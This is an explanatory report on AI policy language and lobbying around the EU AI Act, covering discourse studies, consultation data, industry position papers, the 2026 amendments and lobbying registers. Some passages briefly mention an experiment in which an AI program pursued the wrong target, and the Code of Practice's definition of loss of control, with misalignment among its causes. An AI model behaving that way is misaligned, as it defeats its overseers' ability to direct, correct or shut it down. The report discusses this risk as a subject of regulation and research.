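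"Risk-based" probably fits the concept better than "trustworthy AI" does. A lobbyist can win agreement with the term's ordinary meaning and then ask for an amendment based on the purists' meaning, which excludes general-purpose models. IBM's poll on "precision regulation" relied on a similar gap between a label and its definition. LaCroix and colleagues do not discuss either case.

Their evidence is a series of well-chosen terms, papers and headlines. They did not measure how often speakers retreat to a technical definition or test what audiences understand. Their idea of strategy is also very broad. If a term can be strategic without any intent, as long as the speaker benefits from a foreseeable misunderstanding, many ordinary words would qualify, including some that campaigners on catastrophic risk use.

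LaCroix and colleagues apply the idea to those campaigners' own subject. They argue that words such as "agent" and "intelligence" encourage both utopian and catastrophic stories about AI, and that these stories "crowd out careful assessment". This reverses the accusation that soothing words crowded out catastrophic risk. Their claim may be true of some headlines, but the case for worrying about loss of control does not depend on such words. One can describe the coin experiment without calling the program an agent or saying that it wanted anything. The program still went to the wrong place, and a more powerful system that did the same could cause harm.

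### When "safety" is the favoured word

The words questioned so far have mostly been "trustworthy" and "ethical". Two studies also give reasons to doubt that the vocabulary of safety is a reliable sign that someone takes catastrophic risk seriously, so its spread may not be good news for people who worry about that risk.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety against regulatory oversight. They examine techniques that companies present as answers to public concerns, including encryption and synthetic data for privacy, measures to limit bias, and evaluations and alignment methods for safety. In their view, these techniques also have an ulterior function as "mechanisms of legal influence".

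A company could, for example, publish its own safety tests, help make them the industry standard, and then tell lawmakers that outside inspections would only duplicate them. Even excellent tests could help keep inspectors out in this way. Google similarly used one protection, privacy, as an argument against another in its reply to the Commission on access to data.

Yew and Judge both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which is known for its alignment research, so it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders with no interest in the subject. But a technique can serve an ulterior purpose even if the company didn't develop it for that purpose, and any law that rewards good safety methods gives companies a reason to advertise them.

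Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in OpenAI's public texts from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from the company's website and compared them with its research publications. They grouped related forms, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" counted as one concept, and read the passages that mentioned ethics themselves. These are their totals for the website in four selected years:

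| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Trustworthy | 5 | 3 | 32 | 51 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 |

OpenAI favours "safety" over "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 OpenAI articles used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

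About 17% of OpenAI's research publications mentioned ethics, compared with 4% of the web articles. Two of the three publications that mentioned it most often, including *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), had co-authors from outside the company. Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such partners encourage more explicit discussion of ethics.

The totals are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year, so a rise may only mean that it published more text. Comparisons within a year are more reliable. In 2024, the website of OpenAI, one of the leading developers, used "safe" and related words about 13 times as often as "trustworthy", the EU's favoured term.

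The comparison between "safe" and "alignment" is more relevant to catastrophic risk. In 2022 the two words appeared almost equally often, with 64 and 57 mentions. In 2024 "safe" appeared 17 times as often as "alignment". OpenAI may have become less interested in alignment, or it may have written more about other kinds of safety, such as protecting children and filtering harmful content. Word counts cannot distinguish these explanations, but Wilfley and colleagues found that the web articles grouped many different concerns under the heading of AI safety, which makes the second one plausible.

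The researchers also found that word counts can mislead. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, long before OpenAI wrote much about regulation, but most of these mentions used the word in its machine learning sense, the rule by which a program chooses its next action. Anyone who looked only at the totals would have wrongly concluded that there was an early campaign about government policy.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in significant ethics washing. That label is odd, because they found that OpenAI hardly mentions ethics, so it can't be relying on the word for its reputation. Their evidence fits better with a company that uses safety language the way others use ethical language, though they did not compare OpenAI's language with its actions.

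On catastrophic risk, they repeat an argument from *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, that the company's executives drew attention away from nearer problems such as lost jobs by stressing catastrophic scenarios. This would be another case of crowding out in the opposite direction. But the argument rests on Hao's reporting, not on the counts, which cannot separate catastrophic risk from the other things "safety" covers.

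### From a text to its effects

The discourse studies mostly examine finished texts, so they cannot show how the wording got there or what the drafters would otherwise have written. They differ a great deal in how much they cover and in what they make of catastrophic risk:

| Study | Material | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stamboliev and Christiaens | Two EU documents, mainly one | Not mentioned |
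| Bareis | EU rules and earlier research, with no fixed sample | "Doom" appears only as a theme in stories about AI |
| Evers | 24 documents from the Commission and two companies | Not mentioned |
| LaCroix and colleagues | Selected terms, papers and headlines | A fear that misleading language inflates |
| Yew and Judge | Techniques for privacy, fairness and safety | Alignment methods as a means of legal influence |
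| Wilfley and colleagues | 424 web articles and the research publications of one company | A subject that executives stressed at the expense of others |

None of these researchers observed a trade association, public relations firm, policy centre or event organiser at work. Evers comes closest by including what Google and Microsoft sent to the Commission, but those companies were writing on their own behalf. Stamboliev and Christiaens attribute the tone of the guidelines to industry's dominance, but they infer this cause from the tone itself. Lobbying, a Commission that wanted growth, or ethicists who thought a cooperative tone would get more done could each have produced the same tone.

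The studies are also poor evidence on whether "trustworthy AI" displaced catastrophic risk, because the researchers were looking for other omissions. Most work in a critical tradition concerned with inequality and corporate power, and they find that the texts lack a say for workers, scrutiny of business models and attention to who controls the data. If the vocabulary drew attention away from anything, it is as likely to have been these subjects as human extinction. A researcher worried about loss of control over AI might have found a different gap in the same texts.

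Stamboliev and Christiaens analysed the final guidelines. They could have run a better test by comparing these with the December draft to see how the surrounding language changed when the passage on long-term risks shrank. They would still have needed the members' accounts to learn who reportedly pressed for the cut.

Unusual shared wording would be better evidence of influence than a common theme. IBM and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, for example, used the same phrase in their comments on the draft AI Act. Finding more examples requires comparing many organisations' submissions with one another and with the law. Statistical studies of consultation responses come closer to doing this.

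## Submissions and position papers compared with the EU AI Act

Before it proposes a law, the European Commission usually invites written comments from anyone. Companies, unions, universities and campaigners reply, and many also publish position papers on later drafts. These texts are dated and name their senders, so researchers can compare what different organisations asked for, both with each other and with the adopted law.

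### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

The consultation on the Commission's White Paper on AI, open from February to June 2020, drew 1,216 responses. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of them, excluding those from private citizens and organisations outside the EU, and 460 that did not identify the sender. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of the 505, and the rest came from campaign groups, universities, trade unions, public authorities and others.

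Respondents had answered a series of questions on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Six questions concerned possible harms from AI, such as danger to people's safety, discrimination and actions nobody can explain. Six more concerned mandatory requirements, including human oversight, good training data and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and estimated a typical score for each kind of organisation:

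| Kind of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group wanted binding rules. Business was the least worried and the least supportive of such rules, but its average score for mandatory requirements was still above 4, which is good evidence that industry did not oppose all regulation. Technology companies seemed somewhat less worried than other businesses, though that difference may be due to chance, and they wanted rules about as strict. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with strong AI industries.

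The Commission had proposed these requirements mainly for high-risk AI, however, so a company that expected its products to fall outside that class could rate human oversight "very important" without expecting to provide any. Businesses were more guarded in their written comments. The trade association DigitalEurope asked the Commission to "avoid burdensome requirements for companies serving markets across the world". CCIA Europe, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, objected to strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it was not at fault. It warned of "a chilling effect on innovation".

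None of the six questions about harm mentioned loss of control. Some respondents may have had it in mind when they answered the question on safety, but the scores don't show whether they did. Commission officials were responsible for the omission, since they wrote the questionnaire before any company answered it.

### Evidence in comments to US agencies

US agencies must also invite and consider comments on most proposed rules. Some scholars fear that this procedure leads to "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by sending officials more technical material than anyone else can supply or check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy, using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments and near-identical letters from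 mass campaigns left them with 2,664. They used language models to find and sort the sources that each commenter cited.

Businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and government bodies 2.2 times as many. Companies cited mostly websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

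Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual companies. The differences were largest for legal sources (3.3 times as many) and government documents (2.3 times), but the associations and coalitions cited no more research. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies speak from their own experience and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. An association that specialises in official language is well placed to repeat an agency's preferred phrase back to it with a slightly different meaning, as CIPL did with the "scalable and proportionate approach" of Europe's data protection authorities.

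These results count against the idea that business overwhelms agencies with evidence in written comments, but they do not rule out capture through lobbying, testimony or the press. Tran and colleagues counted sources without judging their quality, and they excluded attached reports, where a company could have put most of its evidence. They also did not measure what the comments achieved. They mention a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the comment led to no change in the binding text. Counting sources also does not capture framing, since a company can ask for "risk-based" rules without citing any evidence.

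### Matching papers to lawmakers' words

In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) tried to connect lobbyists with individual lawmakers by comparing their texts. They gathered nearly 49,000 position papers from about 2,600 associations, unions and campaign groups. They left companies out, partly because companies rarely publish position papers and mostly leave that to their associations.

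Lawmakers' amendments are hard to compare with position papers because an amendment may change only a word or two. The researchers therefore had a language model write the request a lobbyist might have written for each amendment, then used a program to find papers with a similar meaning. They did the same with summaries of speeches. To test the matches, they checked which lawmakers and lobby groups had retweeted or met each other. Given one pair with a known link and one without, their best method ranked the linked pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

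Suresh and colleagues caution that a match shows a shared view, but not necessarily influence. The speeches and amendments they studied come from the parliamentary term that ended in 2019, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. For the Act itself, the best available method is slower and compares a few associations' requests with the articles that lawmakers adopted.

### "Risk-based" as an argument against rules for models

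The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. By the autumn of 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the two institutions that had to agree on the law had each added rules for these models. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to let the Commission extend some of the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The European Parliament went further and proposed duties for every provider of a "foundation model", then a common name for a large general-purpose model.

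On 29 September 2023, a few days before the negotiators met, 15 trade associations published the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023). They wrote that they had "consistently supported a risk-based approach" and that lawmakers were now departing from the Act's "original risk-based and technology-neutral approach". They wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems and foundation models only "if used for high-risk applications". CCIA Europe, which led the group, was blunter in its press release, asking negotiators not to regulate "the underlying technology as such".

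The associations were right that the 2021 proposal sorted AI by its intended use. But their conclusion follows only if "risk-based" means what purists take it to mean, that lawmakers should regulate only uses. The term ordinarily means that duties should grow with the risk. The associations did not explain that they were using the narrower meaning, so a lawmaker who had supported a risk-based law since 2021 could easily feel obliged to agree with them.

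They also used the other favoured words, in statements that committed no one to a particular rule. They supported "promoting trust and innovation in AI" and said their members were "all committed to the safe and responsible development, deployment and use of AI".

The 15 signatures also represent fewer than 15 independent opinions. Four signatories, from France, Italy, Lithuania and Poland, were members of DigitalEurope, which did not sign but published its own paper 17 days later. BSA and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU signed, and in 2020 the same IBM lobbyist held a senior post on a committee of each. CCIA also supported the research in which Ebers later argued that the rules on general-purpose models were not truly risk-based.

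In *AI Act trilogues* (2023), DigitalEurope asked for a "light-touch approach" to general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer cannot prevent every harm that depends on how customers use its model, which is a better reason than the joint letter gave and close to the one CIPL gave in 2021.

DigitalEurope also made a concession that the 15 associations had not. It wrote that if lawmakers did impose duties on models, those duties should match "model-level risks within the control of the model developer". A dangerous ability that comes from training is such a risk, so a duty to test the most capable models for such abilities would be acceptable by this standard, although DigitalEurope wanted any requirements to stay "high-level" and "indicative".

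Neither paper mentions weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk. The associations had plenty of other reasons to object to the drafts, which also covered copyright, energy use and the quality of training data, so it would be unfair to say that they set out to defeat rules on catastrophic risk. Their main request would still have excluded such rules, because a law limited to high-risk applications cannot require anyone to test a model before it has an application.

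### What the associations won and lost

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force the following August. This table sets the associations' main requests beside the text of 2024:

| Request in autumn 2023 | From | The Act in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose models only in high-risk uses | 15 associations | Duties for nearly all such models, and more for those with systemic risk | Lost |
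| Let developers forbid high-risk uses | 15 associations | Such a ban frees a supplier from some duties to help customers, but not from the duties on models | Partly won |
| Treat listed uses as high-risk only if the risk is significant | DigitalEurope | An exemption for listed systems without significant risk, unless they profile people | Mostly won |
| Let companies record that judgement without notifying authorities | DigitalEurope | Companies record it themselves but must also register the system | Mostly won |
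| Drop the assessment of effects on fundamental rights | DigitalEurope | Public bodies and some companies must carry one out | Partly lost |
| Show authorities source code only as a last resort | DigitalEurope | Authorities may see it if documents and tests are not enough | Won |
| Add no transparency rules on copyrighted training data | DigitalEurope | Model providers publish a summary of their training data | Lost |
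| Exempt open-source foundation models | DigitalEurope | An exemption from some duties, but not for models with systemic risk | Partly won |
| Allow at least 48 months before the rules apply | DigitalEurope | 24 to 36 months for high-risk AI, 12 for new general-purpose models | Lost |

The associations got the most of what they asked for on high-risk uses and the least on general-purpose models. Their successes are weak evidence of influence, because DigitalEurope often recommended one institution's draft over the other's. For example, it praised the "significant risk" test, which Parliament had already written. Any organisation that picks a side on each disputed point will see many of its choices in the final law, even if its paper had no effect.

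One similarity in wording looks more promising. Under the Act, a listed system can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". DigitalEurope had suggested that a system should count as high-risk only if it was, among other things, "materially influencing decisions". The phrase is much less common than "risk-based", and DigitalEurope published it about eight weeks before the deal. But Parliament's draft of June 2023 had already used "materially influence" when describing AI in schools and workplaces, and DigitalEurope may well have taken the words from there and applied them to the general test. A historian would need the negotiators' working papers to find out whether they then followed DigitalEurope's suggestion.

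In 2023 DigitalEurope accepted that authorities might need source code as a last resort, which is roughly what the Act allows. But in its *Digital simplification package* (2025), a list of changes it wanted to the new law, it asked lawmakers to delete the power altogether, arguing that authorities could not keep the code safe.

On general-purpose models, lawmakers rejected the associations' central demand and imposed duties that apply whether or not a model is used in a high-risk application. Every provider must respect copyright rules, and most must also document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

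The associations may still have affected the shape of these rules. DigitalEurope had complained that Parliament's duties applied to all foundation models "irrespective of their risk level". In the final Act, the duties for most models cover little more than documentation and copyright, and the duties on risk apply only to the most capable ones. This addresses the complaint and makes the chapter risk-based in the ordinary sense. It also concentrates the law on the models that most concern people worried about catastrophic risk. If the associations' objection had any effect, it narrowed the rules without removing the part that concerns catastrophic risk.

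Officials still call the whole law risk-based. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, is more precise, explaining that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models "according to their capabilities". The associations had wanted lawmakers to use risk as the only criterion.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

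The Act describes the duties for the most capable models only in general terms. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as humans becoming unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and includes misalignment among the possible causes.

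In 2019 the EU expert group reduced its own passage on such dangers to a footnote and added that many people thought them unrealistic. In 2025 EU officials still spoke of trustworthy AI, but developers had to work through a list of risks that included such dangers. Whatever effect the phrase "trustworthy AI" had on the discussion in between, it did not permanently exclude the topic. The change may owe more to the rapid progress of the models after 2022 than to anyone's choice of words.

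The Code also covers how a company organises itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published by the European Commission in October, examines the commitment on who must manage systemic risk. Companies must assign four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and independently checking that the arrangements function. They must give the people in these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". According to the analysis, which borrows ideas from other industries where accidents can kill people, the assignment of the four jobs needed the most clarification.

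The Code is legally weaker than an official European technical standard. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, but the European Parliament's research service points out that following the Code brings no such presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. The Code is currently the EU's most explicit text about losing control of AI, but signing it is voluntary.

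### Did European companies matter more?

Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, argues that smaller European companies had more influence than US companies on what the lawmakers softened, although DigitalEurope and several of the 15 associations had large American members.

Wang reconstructed the negotiations from June 2022 to December 2023, using drafts, official statements, companies' position papers, records of lobbying meetings and news reports. Large multinationals such as Google and Microsoft lobbied heavily during the first year, but by June 2023 lawmakers had made the rules stricter. In mid-2023 two European developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, became much more active. They worked with their governments, and France, Germany and Italy then turned against strict rules.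 The December deal was considerably weaker than Parliament's draft.

Wang attributes the European companies' success to better access, more credible information and values closer to the EU's own. A government that wants Europe to depend less on American technology has more reason to listen when a domestic company says a rule would destroy it than when Google gives the same warning.

The order of events supports Wang, since the concessions came after the European companies intervened. But the 15 associations, including both the European Tech Alliance and the American Chamber of Commerce, published their letter during the same months. The earlier lobbying by the multinationals and their associations failed, but it may have made the governments familiar with an argument they later found convenient.

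In a joint paper of November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such, which they called the risk-based approach. CCIA Europe had asked for the same thing in very similar words seven weeks earlier. But IBM had also asked the Commission in 2021 to regulate uses and "not the AI technology itself", and the idea was common enough by 2023 that the governments could have got it from many sources. The similarity does show that three of the EU's most powerful governments had adopted the narrow meaning of "risk-based" and used it to argue against binding rules for models.

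Wang describes the result as limited duties for a very few models and encouragement to self-regulate for all the others. This slightly understates the result, because providers of ordinary general-purpose models also have binding duties. Whether the associations lost depends on the baseline. The final Act was weaker than Parliament's draft of June 2023, which Wang uses, but stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the associations called the "original" approach and which placed no duties on general-purpose models as such.

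Wang's thesis is one student's work on a complicated negotiation, and the governments may have had reasons that did not come from companies. Still, it is a useful correction to accounts that treat industry as a single bloc based in California.

### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025, before most of the Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed simplifying it through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal gave the associations another chance to get the rules they had opposed in 2023 removed.

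In its June 2025 list, DigitalEurope asked lawmakers to exempt models already on the market until a developer changed them substantially, and to make clear that a company that only adapts somebody else's model does not become a model provider. It did not ask them to abolish the duties on systemic risk. It also wanted the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to become an independent body. DigitalEurope considered independence especially important for the staff who evaluate models with systemic risk, and mentioned Britain's AI Safety Institute as an example.

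Under the exemption for existing models, a model with a dangerous ability could have stayed outside the rules for as long as its developer left it unchanged. But DigitalEurope expected many models to come under the rules gradually, as developers released major updates or new versions. Its request for independent evaluators is harder to describe as an attempt to weaken oversight, although it also wanted the new body to consult a council of industry representatives.

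In March 2026, 48 business organisations signed DigitalEurope's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They included makers of cars, trains, construction equipment and medical devices. Many of their products already have to meet other safety laws, and the signatories objected to proving compliance twice. They wanted the AI Act to stop applying directly to these products, and the Commission to write any AI requirements into the existing product laws instead. They also wanted a separate law passed quickly to postpone the approaching deadlines.

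The signatories did not mention general-purpose models in their letter or use the words "risk-based", "trustworthy" or "responsible". They based their case on competitiveness, digital sovereignty and the cost of compliance, which they estimated at up to €600,000 initially for a small company with a high-risk system. In 2023 the associations had defended the Act's "original" approach against attempts to change it. By 2026 that approach was law, and most of the signatories were concerned mainly about its high-risk rules. They no longer had much reason to use the phrase "risk-based", because it described the rules that imposed these costs.

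The European Parliament approved the amendments on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It said in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the changes preserved the law's "risk-based approach". The Council approved them later that month, as EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the two institutions signed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply.

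The associations got their delay, though not in a separate law. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, moved back by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months to August 2028. The duties for regulated products will now apply 48 months after the Act entered into force, the minimum that DigitalEurope had requested without success in 2023. It had argued, correctly, that technical standards would not be ready and that companies would therefore need the time. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. The delay is therefore as likely to reflect a correct prediction as successful lobbying.

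The associations got only part of what they wanted on regulated products. The signatories had asked for the lighter arrangement to cover all sectors with their own safety laws, including medical devices and radio equipment. Lawmakers moved machinery to that arrangement because the two sets of rules might overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They also banned AI tools that undress people in pictures and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

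The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. In this view, the associations secured a postponement but not the substantive changes they argued for.

The duties on systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025, survived. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, "nothing already in force was rolled back". This is weak evidence that lawmakers defended the duties against industry, since the main associations had not asked for their removal. The duties affect only the few companies that train the most capable models, whereas the high-risk rules affect thousands of manufacturers and software companies. An association with a broad membership will therefore focus on the rules that impose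 costs on most of its members.

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that day. Until then the Commission could not fine a company that ignored them. These rules, which the 15 associations had called a departure from the risk-based approach, became enforceable more than a year before most of the high-risk rules the associations had accepted.

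## Lobbying registers, meeting logs and released documents

Position papers are the part of lobbying that organisations choose to publish. Governments hold records of some of the rest, including declared budgets, politicians' lists of meetings, and letters that officials release under freedom of information laws. Many of the totals drawn from these records come from campaigners against corporate lobbying, whose figures are often more reliable than their conclusions.

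### What an entry contains

The Future Society is a non-profit that works on the governance of advanced AI. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces its EU Transparency Register entry as of that September. The entry lists four people, equivalent to two full-time lobbyists, none of whom has a pass to the European Parliament. It also lists seven meetings with senior people at the Commission. It gives no lobbying costs because, since 2021, organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders instead. Companies must declare their lobbying costs, but only within a range, such as €500,000 to €599,999.

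In the United States, companies that lobby the federal government file quarterly reports under a 1995 law. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* identifies the registrant as OpenAI OpCo, LLC, of San Francisco. The form also covers the company's spending, its lobbyists, the parts of government they contacted and the subjects they raised. For the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI reported spending $1.2 million and listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

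Neither entry shows whether a lobbyist asked for "risk-based" rules. The American definition of lobbying also leaves out most public relations work, because speeches, articles and other material available to the public do not count as lobbying contacts. The European definition is broader, but a company declares a single sum for all the activities that definition covers. Neither system would have separately recorded IBM's poll, its Davos panel or a conversation at a reception.

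Some national registers record more. Germany asks organisations to describe their aims. In *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister, the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that had promoted "beneficial AI", said its aim for the AI Act was to regulate general-purpose models. Ireland records contacts and events. OpenAI's entry on Lobbying.ie lists a visit to its San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by the deputy prime minister, and a minister's attendance at an OpenAI event for small businesses. The history of "trustworthy AI" would be much easier to write if Brussels had kept both kinds of record since 2018.

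### Counting meetings in Brussels

Most counts of AI lobbying in Brussels come from one organisation, Corporate Europe Observatory. It calls itself a "research and campaign group" and wants corporations to have less influence on EU policy. That gives it a reason to find a lot of corporate influence, but it does explain how it counts.

Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, analysed the meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had published by 16 January 2023. Parltrack, a project that collects data from Parliament's website, supplied 35,287 entries. The Observatory kept those that mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on it, and sorted the visitors by type. That November, in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, researchers repeated the count for 2023 and added the meetings of senior Commission officials:

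| Meetings on AI | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
| MEPs, January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | About 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Companies and trade associations make up a little under half of the EU register, based on the totals in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl and the Observatory. If every registered organisation were equally likely to get a meeting, business would have about half of them. Until 2023 its share of meetings with MEPs was not far above that. Its share with senior Commission officials was much higher. It also exceeded the business share across all subjects in 2025, when companies and business associations accounted for 69% of meetings with commissioners'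 staff, according to press figures that LobbyControl cites.

The ranking of individual organisations was less one-sided. Google had the most meetings with MEPs in the first count, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18. Microsoft had 14, the campaign group European Digital Rights had 11, and Meta had 10.

These logs have large gaps. At the time, only the MEPs who led work on a law had to publish their meetings, and some did so only after the Observatory contacted them. Neither MEPs' assistants nor the national diplomats who negotiate in the Council had to publish their meetings, although one assistant told Schyns that assistants and advisers "do the drafting". Parliament has since extended the duty to all MEPs and their assistants, as Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) explains, but they may still meet lobbyists who have not registered.

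A count also cannot show whether the meetings caused anything. The busiest month of 2023 was March, with 67 meetings, when the two MEPs in charge of the AI Act proposed to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Many of the lobbyists were therefore reacting to an existing text. Parliament later replaced that proposal with separate duties for foundation models. The Observatory thinks the lobbying worked, which is plausible, but conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss also disliked the high-risk proposal.

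The Observatory was wrong about how the negotiations would end. In February 2023, Schyns considered strict obligations for general-purpose AI highly unlikely. In November, the Observatory wrote that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models. A few weeks later, negotiators agreed on binding duties for nearly all such models. Business had had seven times as many senior Commission meetings as civil society but did not get its main demand, so its access did not determine the rules, though it may have softened them.

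In 2025 the Observatory and LobbyControl made a similar complaint about the drafting of the Code of Practice, arguing that companies had lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports their conclusion that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process". The lobbying, if it happened, did not remove loss of control from the risks that developers must assess.

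The imbalance continued when the Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus, its package of changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. Of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to LobbyControl. The Commission called these workshops "reality checks" on how existing rules work in practice. Companies have to follow the rules, so it makes sense to invite many of them, but the people the rules protect also know something about how well they work.

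### What technology companies declare in Brussels

In May 2026, the 23 biggest lobbying spenders in the technology sector declared a combined €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Finance was the second-highest industry, with nearly €67 million. Meta declared the most of any company, at least €10 million, followed within the sector by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million.

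A wider count of lobbying spending, covering the whole digital industry including smaller spenders, rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, according to the Observatory. Euronews (2025) reported that it had reached €151 million by October 2025. The €73 million figure comes from a separate series with a narrower definition, so it does not represent a fall from €151 million.

These sums pay for lobbying on many subjects, including data protection and data centres. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* reports that AI came up in 58 of the industry's 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025. That is about 40%, which gives a rough idea of AI's share of the lobbying. Not all of those meetings were about the AI Act, let alone its vocabulary.

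The figures are also fairly unreliable, because registration is voluntary and nobody can fine a company for a false entry. LobbyControl and the Observatory use the bottom of each declared range and believe their total is too low. But when they complained about suspicious entries in 2025, the register's staff made corrections worth €47.7 million, and all but €2.5 million of that came from reducing or deleting entries. The two groups try to remove such errors before adding up their totals, and in 2026 they dropped 16 of 189 entries as implausibly high.

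Public relations and lobbying firms have to report what each client pays them, but their reports do not always match those of their clients. The food company Danone declared payments to the consultancy Acumen Public Affairs for 2025, but LobbyControl could not find Danone among the clients Acumen listed for the same period.

The register's lists of members and funders are more useful for working out whom an intermediary represents. In September 2022 BSA, the software trade association, promoted a letter urging EU institutions to reject rules for general-purpose AI. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed it. The organisation says that sponsors have no vote and that it forms its positions with its member associations. But the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had advised its network not to sign, because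 without rules for the models the burden would fall on the small companies that build on them.

Meta used a similar method in 2024, when it coordinated an open letter under the name "EU needs AI". At least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it, according to LobbyControl. An official who counted the signatures would have overestimated how many organisations had reached this opinion independently.

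### Lobbying and election money in Washington

Companies spend more on lobbying in Washington. Meta reported $5.99 million for the second quarter of 2026 alone, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million, according to Axios. Anthropic reported $1.97 million and Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, $1.25 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta was again the biggest spender among large technology companies in the third quarter, with $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

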